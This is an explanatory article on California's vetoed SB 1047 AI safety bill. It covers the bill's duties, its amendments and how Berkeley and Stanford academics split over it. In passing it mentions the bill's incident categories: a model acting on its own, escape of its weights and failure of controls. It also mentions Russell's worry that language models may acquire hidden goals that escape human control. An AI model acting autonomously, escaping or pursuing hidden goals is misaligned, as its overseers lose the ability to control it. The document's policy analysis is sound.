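# Berkeley and Stanford Academics on Opposite Sides of California's SB 1047

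## What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent those models from causing, or materially helping someone to cause, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

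The bill divided academic computer scientists. Stuart Russell, its best-known academic backer in the state, founded UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which studies how to build AI systems that stay under human control. Fei-Fei Li, its best-known academic critic, in 2024 co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a cross-disciplinary institute for AI research and policy. The two sides disagreed partly about what the bill's wording meant, and legislators amended that wording ten times between March and late August.

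### Passage and sponsors

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes made since May by 30 to 9 on 29 August. Press releases from Wiener's office give slightly different counts for the last two votes. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the final Senate vote as 29 to 9. The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

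In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it, while the legislator who carries it is its author. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. The third sponsor was Economic Security California Action, whose director, Teri Olle, spoke instead of holding "Big Tech" to account for its unchecked power. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern signed on as coauthors.

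### The models and the harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, which both houses approved and sent to the governor. Almost all of it depends on the term "covered model". Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices, by the developer's reasonable assessment. In June 2024 the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

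From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the threshold for the number of operations every year. It could not have changed the $100 million floor, which would have risen only with inflation. If computing costs fell enough that a dangerous model could be trained for $40 million, the Legislature would have had to pass another law to cover it.

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, though people often call them "open source", as the committee's analysts did. According to the analysts, outside experts can examine an open model but bad actors can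 also alter it, whereas a closed model is harder to abuse but also harder for independent experts to check.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or further training on additional data. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and it can add skills or remove safeguards. A law that puts duties on a model's developer therefore has to specify who counts as the developer after someone else fine-tunes the model.

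Under the enrolled text, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. That computing threshold was a little under a third of the one for a new model. A copy fine-tuned with less computation, or for $10 million or less, would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties would still have extended to it. They would also have extended to unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

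Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. A cheaper fine-tune, the kind most people who download a model do, was therefore neither a derivative nor a new model. This appears to be a drafting error, since the dollar figure makes sense as a minimum for new models but very little sense as one for derivatives. A court might well have interpreted the bill to close the gap. Even on the literal reading, the original developer's testing had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning at any price.

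The harms that the bill targeted had their own term, "critical harm". It covered four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- the same scale of loss from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime, of a kind requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if a person did it;
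- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of critical harm excluded discrimination, fraud on an ordinary scale, deepfakes and job losses. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This exception relates to what researchers call marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do. The definition also left out harms from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm.

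"Reasonable care" is the standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. A defendant meets it by taking the precautions that a sensible person in the same position would have taken, even if those precautions fail. The enrolled text listed four considerations for a court, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

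### The developer's duties

The bill's first requirements applied before training began. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing the protections, tests and procedures that would meet its duty of care, in enough detail for a third party to check whether the company was following it. The protocol had to explain how testing would account for later modifications to the model and when the company would shut the model down. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying it out. The company had to review the protocol every year and publish a copy, with redactions only where needed to protect public safety or trade secrets or to comply with confidentiality law. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version. The company also had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers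 such as state hacking groups.

The shutdown capability also had to exist before training started. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of the covered model, the covered model itself where the developer controlled it, and any derivatives the developer controlled. Critics called this a kill switch. The enrolled text did not require developers to be able to shut down copies on strangers' computers, because developers do not control those copies.

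Next, before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and, as far as possible, to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The one outright prohibition would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

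The developer would have decided for itself whether to release a model, without needing government approval. Within 30 days of the model's first release or use, it would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and then a new statement every year for as long as the model stayed in use.

Starting in 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor its unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. The Government Operations Agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to write binding rules for these audits, so auditors in the first year, working in a field that barely existed, would have had little guidance beyond "best practices".

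Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Safety incidents included theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the model's controls, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. An incident would have counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

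The whistleblower section would have applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Developers could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports about such a risk were protected even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who made a complaint.

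The bill would also have placed duties on firms that operate large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, keep records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. The bill defined these clusters as having a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days.

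### Enforcement, the board and CalCompute

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. From 2026, the largest penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. As written, the bill would have exposed a company with poor paperwork to a court order and legal fees, rather than a percentage fine, if its model had hurt nobody and posed no imminent danger. The bill would also have voided contract terms meant to shift liability onto customers.

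A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. The board would have had one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, one expert each in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure security, two academics with expertise in AI, and two members chosen by the Senate Rules Committee. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. That condition could have been awkward for the academic seats, since AI professors often start or advise companies.

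The bill's other half, which got far less attention, was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. Training and studying large models takes more computing than most university departments can pay for, and Wiener's office presented the cluster as a way to let startups, researchers and community groups take part in large-scale AI development. A consortium of 14 people from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public-interest groups and state agencies would have drawn up a plan by 1 January 2026. Private research institutions could also have had seats. The consortium was to make reasonable efforts to place the cluster within the University of California system, which includes Berkeley. The section would have taken effect only if a later state budget paid for it, and would then have required a framework and a report, leaving the machines for later.

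### How the text changed

The February bill was much harsher than the one Newsom vetoed. As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) set no minimum training cost for covered models, and it could cover a model with capabilities similar to those of a 10^26-operation model even if its training had used less computing. A developer could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify that finding under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. In an emergency or after harm, a court could order the model deleted.

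By 5 June, the California Legislature had amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) to include the $100 million floor and to replace the determination with a "limited duty exemption" that required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The California Chamber of Commerce still saw a catch-22, since developers had to decide whether a model was safe before training it.

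The Assembly privacy committee agreed that the rule was confusing. At its hearing on 18 June, it proposed dropping the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have the same duties, and requiring outside audits. It also rewrote the shutdown rule to let companies build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so that the open-source community could "rest easy" that downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch.

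The committee was less certain about fine-tuning. Using leaked and possibly unreliable figures, it estimated that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), while OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety against every modification using up to a third of the original computing. Its amendments nevertheless replaced the 5 June threshold of 25 percent of the original training computing with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, and allowed the state to change it starting in 2027.

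Wiener announced the last big round of amendments on 15 August in response to industry advice, and *Bill Texts* (2024), from the tracking site LegiScan, lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and added the $10 million test for fine-tuning.

| | Introduced, 7 February | Amended, 5 June | Committee version, 18 June | Enrolled, 3 September |
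|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered model** | Over 10^26 operations, or similar capability | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same; state may change the operations figure from 2027 | Same as 18 June |
| **Standard** | Positive safety determination, or a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | Limited duty exemption, or "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance"; no exemption | "Reasonable care" |
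| **Perjury** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; signed statement to the Attorney General |
| **State body** | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | Same | Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No Division; nine-member board |
| **Full shutdown** | All copies and derivatives in "a person's" custody, control or possession | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator; standard-licence copies exempt | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only those models and derivatives the developer controls |
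| **Fine-tuned model becomes someone else's responsibility** | Never; a modified copy stays a derivative | Above 25 percent of the original training computing | At 3×10^25 operations | At 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |

Whether some of the professors' criticisms fit the bill depends on when they wrote them. An open letter from the spring that criticizes the perjury provision, or the shutdown of every copy of a model, describes the bill accurately as it then stood, but the same criticism was out of date by September. Objections to the 10^26 figure, to liability for what other people do with a model, or to regulating models instead of their uses apply to every version in the table.

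## Who took which side at Berkeley and Stanford

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued against SB 1047 in a commentary for *Fortune* on 6 August 2024. The next day, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) expressed strong support for the bill to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses. The signers were Stuart Russell of Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard.

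Some Berkeley researchers publicly opposed the bill in the same week that Russell endorsed it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led the business opposition, reported that academic AI researchers at nine universities had signed a statement against the bill. Seven were University of California (UC) campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. The other two were Stanford and the University of Southern California (USC). The UC signers included professors as well as postdocs and graduate students, but everyone who signed from Stanford and USC was a postdoc or a graduate student.

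CalChamber did not publish the signers' names or number, or break the UC group down by campus, so it is unclear how many Berkeley researchers signed or whether any of them were professors. The researchers signed before Senator Wiener announced the amendments of 15 August. CalChamber's summary described an even earlier version of the bill, which included a "positive safety determination" that legislators had dropped by June. Some signers may have viewed the final text more favorably, but their objections to the science of forecasting AI risk and to the bill's effect on open models would still have applied.

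### The two letters to the governor

After the Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, both sides collected signatures to send to Newsom. Only academics signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which was released in the week before 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers told Newsom that they had differing views about the bill and the risks it addressed, but all wanted him to sign it. The letter has 81 signers: 29 professors of some rank, 37 doctoral students, seven postdocs, and eight research staff, fellows and directors of research centres. The bill's sponsors claimed "over 70 academic researchers" in a summary reproduced in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *sb 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. That figure is consistent with a slightly earlier count.

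Opponents published their own letter, *Open Letter* (2023), asking Newsom to veto the bill. The page is stamped as last updated on 16 September 2023, but that is almost five months before Wiener introduced the bill, so the organisers must have meant 2024. The list has 228 numbered entries but only 224 different names, because Mike Maples, Ron Williams, Bryan Vann and Dean Gebert each appear twice.

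Anyone could sign the veto letter, and academics were a small minority of those who did. Nearly half of the signers described themselves as founders, senior executives or investors. Many others were engineers or worked for think tanks and trade groups. Only 21 named a university. The number of academics may be a little higher, since two people gave initials (KU and CPP) that could stand for universities, and another signed as "Dr" without naming an employer. The first three signers listed are Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, which could easily make it look like a letter from academics.

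The table below counts people by the title and affiliation they gave. "Professor" includes assistant, associate and emeritus professors. A degree from either university does not by itself count as an affiliation, although the organisers of the supporting letter advertised such ties. They noted, for example, that Max Tegmark of MIT has a Berkeley doctorate.

| | Supporting letter | Veto letter |
|---|---|---|
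| **All signers** | 81 | 224 (228 entries) |
| Signers who named a university | 81 | 21 |
| Professors at any university | 29 | 9 |
| **Berkeley, all signers** | 28 | 4 |
| Professors | 4 | 3 |
| Staff, fellows and visiting scholars | 6 | 0 |
| Postdocs | 4 | 0 |
| Doctoral students | 14 | 1 |
| **Stanford, all signers** | 5 | 2 |
| Professors | 0 | 1 |
| Directors of research centres | 1 | 0 |
| Doctoral students | 4 | 0 |
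| Master's students | 0 | 1 |
| **Professors at other California universities** | 2 | 2 |

The totals of 81 and 224 are hard to compare because one letter was for academics and the other was for everybody. Among professors at California universities, six signed each letter. The supporters were the four from Berkeley, plus Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at UC Santa Cruz, and Paul Rosenbloom, an emeritus computer scientist at USC. The opponents were the three from Berkeley, plus Surya Ganguli of Stanford, William Wang of UC Santa Barbara and Xin Eric Wang of UC Santa Cruz.

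### How Berkeley divided

Berkeley's signatories favoured the bill 28 to 4, but the professors among them split 4 to 3. The four who asked Newsom to sign it were Russell; Bin Yu, a statistician; Hany Farid, who works on detecting manipulated images; and AnnaLee Saxenian of the School of Information, known for her research on Silicon Valley's economy. Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia asked him to veto it. All seven except Saxenian hold posts in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, which teaches most of Berkeley's AI courses, so the professors who signed from that department split evenly.

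A fourth professor in the department, Ben Recht, also opposed the bill but did not sign the veto letter. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page of criticism from a group whose founder signed the letter, quotes Recht as saying "there's just absolutely no need for it". The bill still contained the Frontier Model Division when Context Fund compiled the page, so Recht was commenting on an earlier draft. Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia were objecting to the final text, since they asked for a veto, which only makes sense after a bill has passed.

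Counting Recht, Berkeley's publicly identified professors were evenly split on SB 1047, so it is hard to describe Berkeley as the university that supported the bill. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, a Reason article hostile to the bill, presented Stoica, who directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, as an ally of Li.

The supporting letter's lead at Berkeley came from people below the rank of professor. They included Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of CHAI; Jessica Newman, who directs Berkeley's AI Security Initiative; Anthony Barrett, a visiting scholar there; and Andrew Critch, a research scientist. A policy fellow, a public scholar, four postdocs and 14 doctoral students also signed. Nine of the students were in computer science, two in statistics, and one each in mathematics, business and bioengineering. Romil Bhardwaj was the only Berkeley student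 to sign the veto letter.

Berkeley's junior researchers and staff may have favoured the bill on balance, but this 24-to-1 margin probably exaggerates how much. People usually hear about open letters from colleagues, so signatures tend to come in clusters, and a campus with a well-known centre for AI safety will produce more of them than its general opinion would predict. Only Nitzberg gave CHAI as his affiliation, so it is unclear from the list how many of the students and postdocs worked with Russell. Berkeley researchers, possibly many, also signed the August statement, but the table cannot include those whose names and numbers CalChamber left out.

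### How Stanford divided

Most of Stanford's best-known critics of SB 1047 did not sign the veto letter. Li argued against the bill in *Fortune*. Andrew Ng, an adjunct professor of computer science who co-founded Google Brain, and Mark Lemley, a law professor, also opposed it. Context Fund's page lists Ng among the critics, but in the passage it quotes, he attacks the 2023 statement on extinction risk and does not mention SB 1047. Ganguli was the only Stanford professor who signed the letter, and he added a message asking Newsom to regulate uses of AI and leave open-source developers alone. Michael Ryan, a master's student, also signed.

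Five people from Stanford signed the letter supporting the bill, and none gave a professor's title. The most senior was Paul Edwards, co-director of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which studies threats to the survival of civilisation. The other four were doctoral students: Tess Hegarty in civil engineering, and Jared Moore, Victor Lecomte and Pratyusha Ria Kalluri in computer science, which is Li's department.

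Among faculty who took a position, Stanford's leaned against the bill much more clearly than Berkeley's leaned for it. Stanford's students were divided. An unknown number of Stanford students and postdocs signed the August statement, while four Stanford students signed the supporting letter and one signed the veto letter. Those five are too few to generalise from.

Sneha Revanur, the Stanford student who did most for the bill, signed neither letter. An undergraduate in the class of 2026, she is the founder and president of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. According to The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener invited the group early in the year to help build support. It later coordinated much of the Hollywood campaign, in which 120 celebrities, including the actor Mark Ruffalo and the television producer Shonda Rhimes, signed a letter to Newsom. Because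 a sponsor works on a bill for months and argues for it in the Capitol, Revanur probably had more influence on SB 1047 than any of the professors who signed a letter in September, except possibly Russell.

Revanur thought she was in a minority on campus. She told The Stanford Daily that AI work at Stanford was mainly about advancing the technology, and that only a fraction of students concentrated on policy or risk. In May 2025, after the veto, Andrew Bempong, a master's student in computer science, took the other side in an essay for the same newspaper, *SB 1047 and the enduring tech-policy divide*. He argued that prominent Stanford AI researchers had rebutted the bill's premise "time and time again", though he named only Li. He also described the Frontier Model Division as part of the bill, although Wiener had removed it nine months earlier.

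### Whether the institutes took a position

There is little sign that either HAI, which Li helped to run, or CHAI, which Russell founded, officially took part in the dispute. The June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the organisations that had declared support or opposition, and HAI, CHAI, Stanford and the University of California are not among them. Academic bodies could register a position, since the listed supporters include Chapman University, in Southern California, and student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. The list dates from 18 June, before most of the public argument, so an institute could have taken a position later. But when Russell and Nitzberg signed the supporting letter in September, a footnote explained that everyone had signed in a personal capacity.

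HAI's leaders, including Li, sounded more like a single camp. Russell Wald, the institute's executive director, told The Stanford Daily in October 2024, three weeks after the veto, that governments should regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology itself. He worried that laws based on speculative fears would hinder students' safety research. But he also favoured mandatory incident reporting, modelled on aviation, which was close to one of SB 1047's requirements. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, another HAI official, Daniel Zhang, commented on it in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He doubted that other governments would copy California's AI rules as readily as they copy privacy laws. This prediction did not commit HAI to a view of the bill's merits.

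Berkeley probably came closer than Stanford to taking an institutional position, and that position was against the bill. The AI Alliance, an international association of technology developers, researchers and adopters, published a statement favouring a veto, and it counts UC Berkeley among its founding members and collaborators. The Alliance signed the statement collectively, so Berkeley's administration may not have approved the wording, and the statement did not bind Russell and the other 27 Berkeley supporters of the bill. Through its membership, however, Berkeley had a formal link to the opposition, and Stanford did not.

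### How far the signers spoke for academics

Both camps claimed to have the scientists behind them. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, added a message to the veto letter "on behalf of the CA scientific and startup community", and some opponents claimed that an overwhelming majority of AI scientists were against the bill. The signatures don't support that claim. Among people who named a university, the supporting letter has nearly four times as many names as the veto letter. Even if academics made up most of the August statement's signatories, whose number is unknown, they would be a majority only of those who signed something.

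The supporters' lead also doesn't show that a majority of faculty backed the bill. The signers were self-selected, and campaigners recruited them. The supporting letter appeared on a website that promoted the bill, and the veto letter had its own dedicated site. Many people had mixed feelings about SB 1047 by September, after ten rounds of amendments, and they had no letter to sign. Berkeley and Stanford each have well over a thousand professors, and eight of them signed one of the September letters. Even with Li, Recht, Ng, Lemley and a few others added, the total would be a very small part of either faculty.

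A survey of academics on SB 1047 would have been better evidence, but there does not seem to have been one. Campaigners had polls of voters and tech workers. For researchers, Wiener's office cited a survey about AI risk in general, reporting in a press release on the California State Senate website that 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority in AI research and 73 percent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The figures are evidence that worry about severe harm was not limited to a fringe of the field, but they don't show how the same people would have voted on the bill. A researcher could want more safety work and still think a state liability law was a bad way to get it, which was roughly Wald's position.

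Clark Barrett, a research professor of computer science who co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, signed neither letter in 2024, and his silence is hard to interpret. A year later, Wiener put forward SB 53, a narrower bill that required transparency from developers. Barrett called it "a positive step" in a release on the California State Senate website, and Russell also backed it.

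## The case for the bill

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that it mostly asked AI companies to keep promises they had already made. The largest developers had pledged to test their models for severe risks and to hold back any they could not make safe, but a company that broke its pledge faced no penalty. In the letter of 7 August and the academics' letter of September, Russell and other professors asked the state to impose one.

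### The letter of 7 August

Bengio and his co-signers Hinton, Lessig and Russell expected the next generation of models to bring severe risks if companies developed them carelessly. They worried about people using AI to attack critical infrastructure or build weapons, and about AI agents, which take significant actions without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but thought them likely and serious enough to justify testing. They saw a real possibility that some would arrive within years.

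They mainly argued that the bill required little. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Companies would assess their own risks and would not need government permission to train or release a model. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which would have made a developer pay for a catastrophe no matter how careful it had been.

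The professors called the bill light-touch before the amendments of 15 August softened it. The earlier text required developers to provide "reasonable assurances" of safety, as TIME reported when it published the letter, so the description became more accurate after the amendments. Hinton praised the bill in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, saying that AI needed "legislation with real teeth". The two descriptions can both be true if the bill imposed few duties but a court could enforce them.

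Some investors had dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction scenarios". The professors answered that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them, and if the risks were real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first point is a good argument about damages, since a company would owe nothing if no catastrophe happened. It is less convincing about the rest of the bill, which would have required companies to pay auditors, write a protocol and file annual statements even if the danger was imaginary.

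Opponents also claimed that the bill would drive startups out of California. The professors replied that it applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, which was beyond the means of all but the largest startups. It also applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters to Texas. To avoid the bill, a company would have had to give up the Californian market, then the world's fifth-largest economy, and the professors thought it absurd to expect that. This seems to me their best reply, because it depends only on the bill's text. They also claimed that European and Chinese rules were stricter and that safety checks would increase public confidence in AI, but gave no details of either.

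The professors' argument from other industries is harder to assess. They wrote that aircraft and medicines became safe through deliberate effort by companies and governments, and that the results were "horrific" when regulators let Boeing regulate itself, presumably referring to the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But in the same letter they recommended SB 1047 partly because it relied on companies' self-assessments. A supporter could reply that Boeing's problem was that nobody checked its self-assessments, whereas the bill would have added outside auditors, published protocols and protection for whistleblowers. The professors "strongly" endorsed the whistleblower section, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some leading companies. That section matters more under self-assessment than it would under licensing, because employees may be the only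 people who know that a company has skipped a test.

The professors agreed with many opponents that federal law would be better, but did not expect any because Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The ruling made it harder for agencies to interpret old statutes to cover AI. Bengio (2024), replying in *Fortune* to Li's commentary there, shared her preference for federal rules but thought state action was indispensable without them. Lessig told TIME that no place was better suited than California to go first, because so many of the top AI companies were there.

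Some supporters thought the bill had flaws but that Newsom should sign it anyway. Newsom had to sign or veto the bill, and Herbert Lin, who studies cybersecurity policy at Stanford, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that making it law was the best way to improve it (Lin, 2024, *California's AI safety bill is under fire*).

### Why the academics wanted liability

The September *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* contains the most complete argument for the bill. It begins with commitments that developers had already made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to check whether their models had crossed them, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The last commitment went further than SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release and commercial use of an unreasonably risky model but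 not its development.

The signers also argued that promises like these don't last, because companies are under intense pressure to release models quickly and a company that takes precautions falls behind one that doesn't. The signers gave no examples, but witnesses at a US Senate hearing on 17 September did, according to the transcript by Hendrix (2024), *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. David Evan Harris, the Berkeley public scholar who signed the letter, had worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023. He said Facebook decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family, but TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook and Instagram later brought in very similar videos to win users back.

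Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a joint board. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the joint board to approve the release of products built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a Google event, and Toner also mentioned concerns inside the company that it had not fully kept its safety commitments before the launch.

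Witnesses picked these few cases to make a point, and Harris's is about video feeds rather than dangerous capabilities. Harris also acknowledged that TikTok was an exception and had been hiring many of the safety staff other companies had let go. Still, Toner's example from India is what the academics were worried about. Two companies wrote a rule, one of them broke it during an important launch, and no outsider could do anything about it.

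The signers favored liability because they thought that when AI causes harm, the cost should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm rather than on the victims, a familiar idea in the economics of accident law. This is also why they rejected the proposal to regulate only the "application layer", the products and services that people build with a model. If a terrorist uses a model to attack a power grid, there is no law-abiding application developer to regulate. The signers agreed that the terrorist should be held responsible, but Californian product rules won't deter him, whereas the model's developer could have tested for the capability beforehand.

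They reassured Newsom that the liability would be narrow. A developer would have to pay damages only if four conditions all held:

1. The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million in damage or a comparably grave harm, in one of the ways the bill listed.
2. Training the model had taken more than $100 million and more than 10^26 operations, which the signers believed was more than any existing model.
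3. A search engine, a weaker AI model or public information could not have replaced the model and led to the same harm.
4. The developer had failed to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of that outcome.

The four conditions fairly summarize how a developer could have become liable for a catastrophe, but they don't cover every case in which it could have ended up in court. The second condition omits costly fine-tunes, which were included in a Brookings commentary urging Newsom to judge the bill by its text instead of popular misrepresentations. The Attorney General could also have sought penalties for violations that led to smaller harms or posed an imminent threat.

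The signers then anticipated the objection that liability would scare companies away from releasing good models. They argued that the prospect of paying damages could make a release unprofitable only if the developer itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high. Suppose a company expects a model to earn $1 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. The company would hold the model back only if it put the chance of being liable for that catastrophe above 2 percent, and few people would want it to release a model that dangerous.

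I think "only" is too strong. A company might also hold a model back because it fears a court will mistakenly find it negligent, or because legal fees are too high. Liability can also deter too little. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a $50 billion judgment would not frighten a company worth $5 billion any more than a $5 billion judgment would. Liability alone is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, the ones the bill was about. This is a reason to want the bill's duties to test and plan before release, which would have applied whether or not the company could afford the damages.

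The academics pointed out that liability was not new, since AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law. This suggests that the bill was moderate, and the signers argued that what it would add was mostly incentives. "Reasonable care" does not prescribe any particular test, so the standard would rise as methods improved, and companies would have a reason to keep up and to pay for better methods.

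They also answered critics who said that the science of AI safety was too immature for mandatory testing by pointing out that companies were already testing their models. Employees of leading AI companies agreed, saying in a statement that Axios published on 9 September that it was "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harms. The bill's sponsors counted more than 120 such employees among its supporters in their joint release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Their support is good evidence that companies could run the tests, but weaker evidence that a model that passes them is safe.

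The last step in the argument concerned open-weight models. A company can't recall weights once it has published them, so the academics thought it should be held responsible for the decision to publish, which it would still make alone. They accepted that some companies might release less as a result, and said that "this would not be a bad thing".

### Russell's own standard

Russell wanted a much stricter law than SB 1047. In July 2023, seven months before Wiener introduced the bill, he argued to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that societies regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines by requiring providers to show that a product meets safety criteria before they sell it. If a provider can't do that, he added, "so be it". He also included sandwiches, because food safety experts had assured him that they were subject to far more regulations than AI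 systems. The August 2024 letter compared AI with sandwich shops and hairdressers, and Russell used the sandwich shop comparison again in 2025 when he endorsed SB 53.

He had several reasons for being so strict. He studies how people can keep control of machines that become more capable than humans. He thinks language models make this harder because developers train them to imitate human writing. The models may pick up human-like goals as a result, and nobody understands their internal workings well enough to find out which. He also distrusted impressive performance. His group had shown that an average player could use an unusual but legal style of play to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player.

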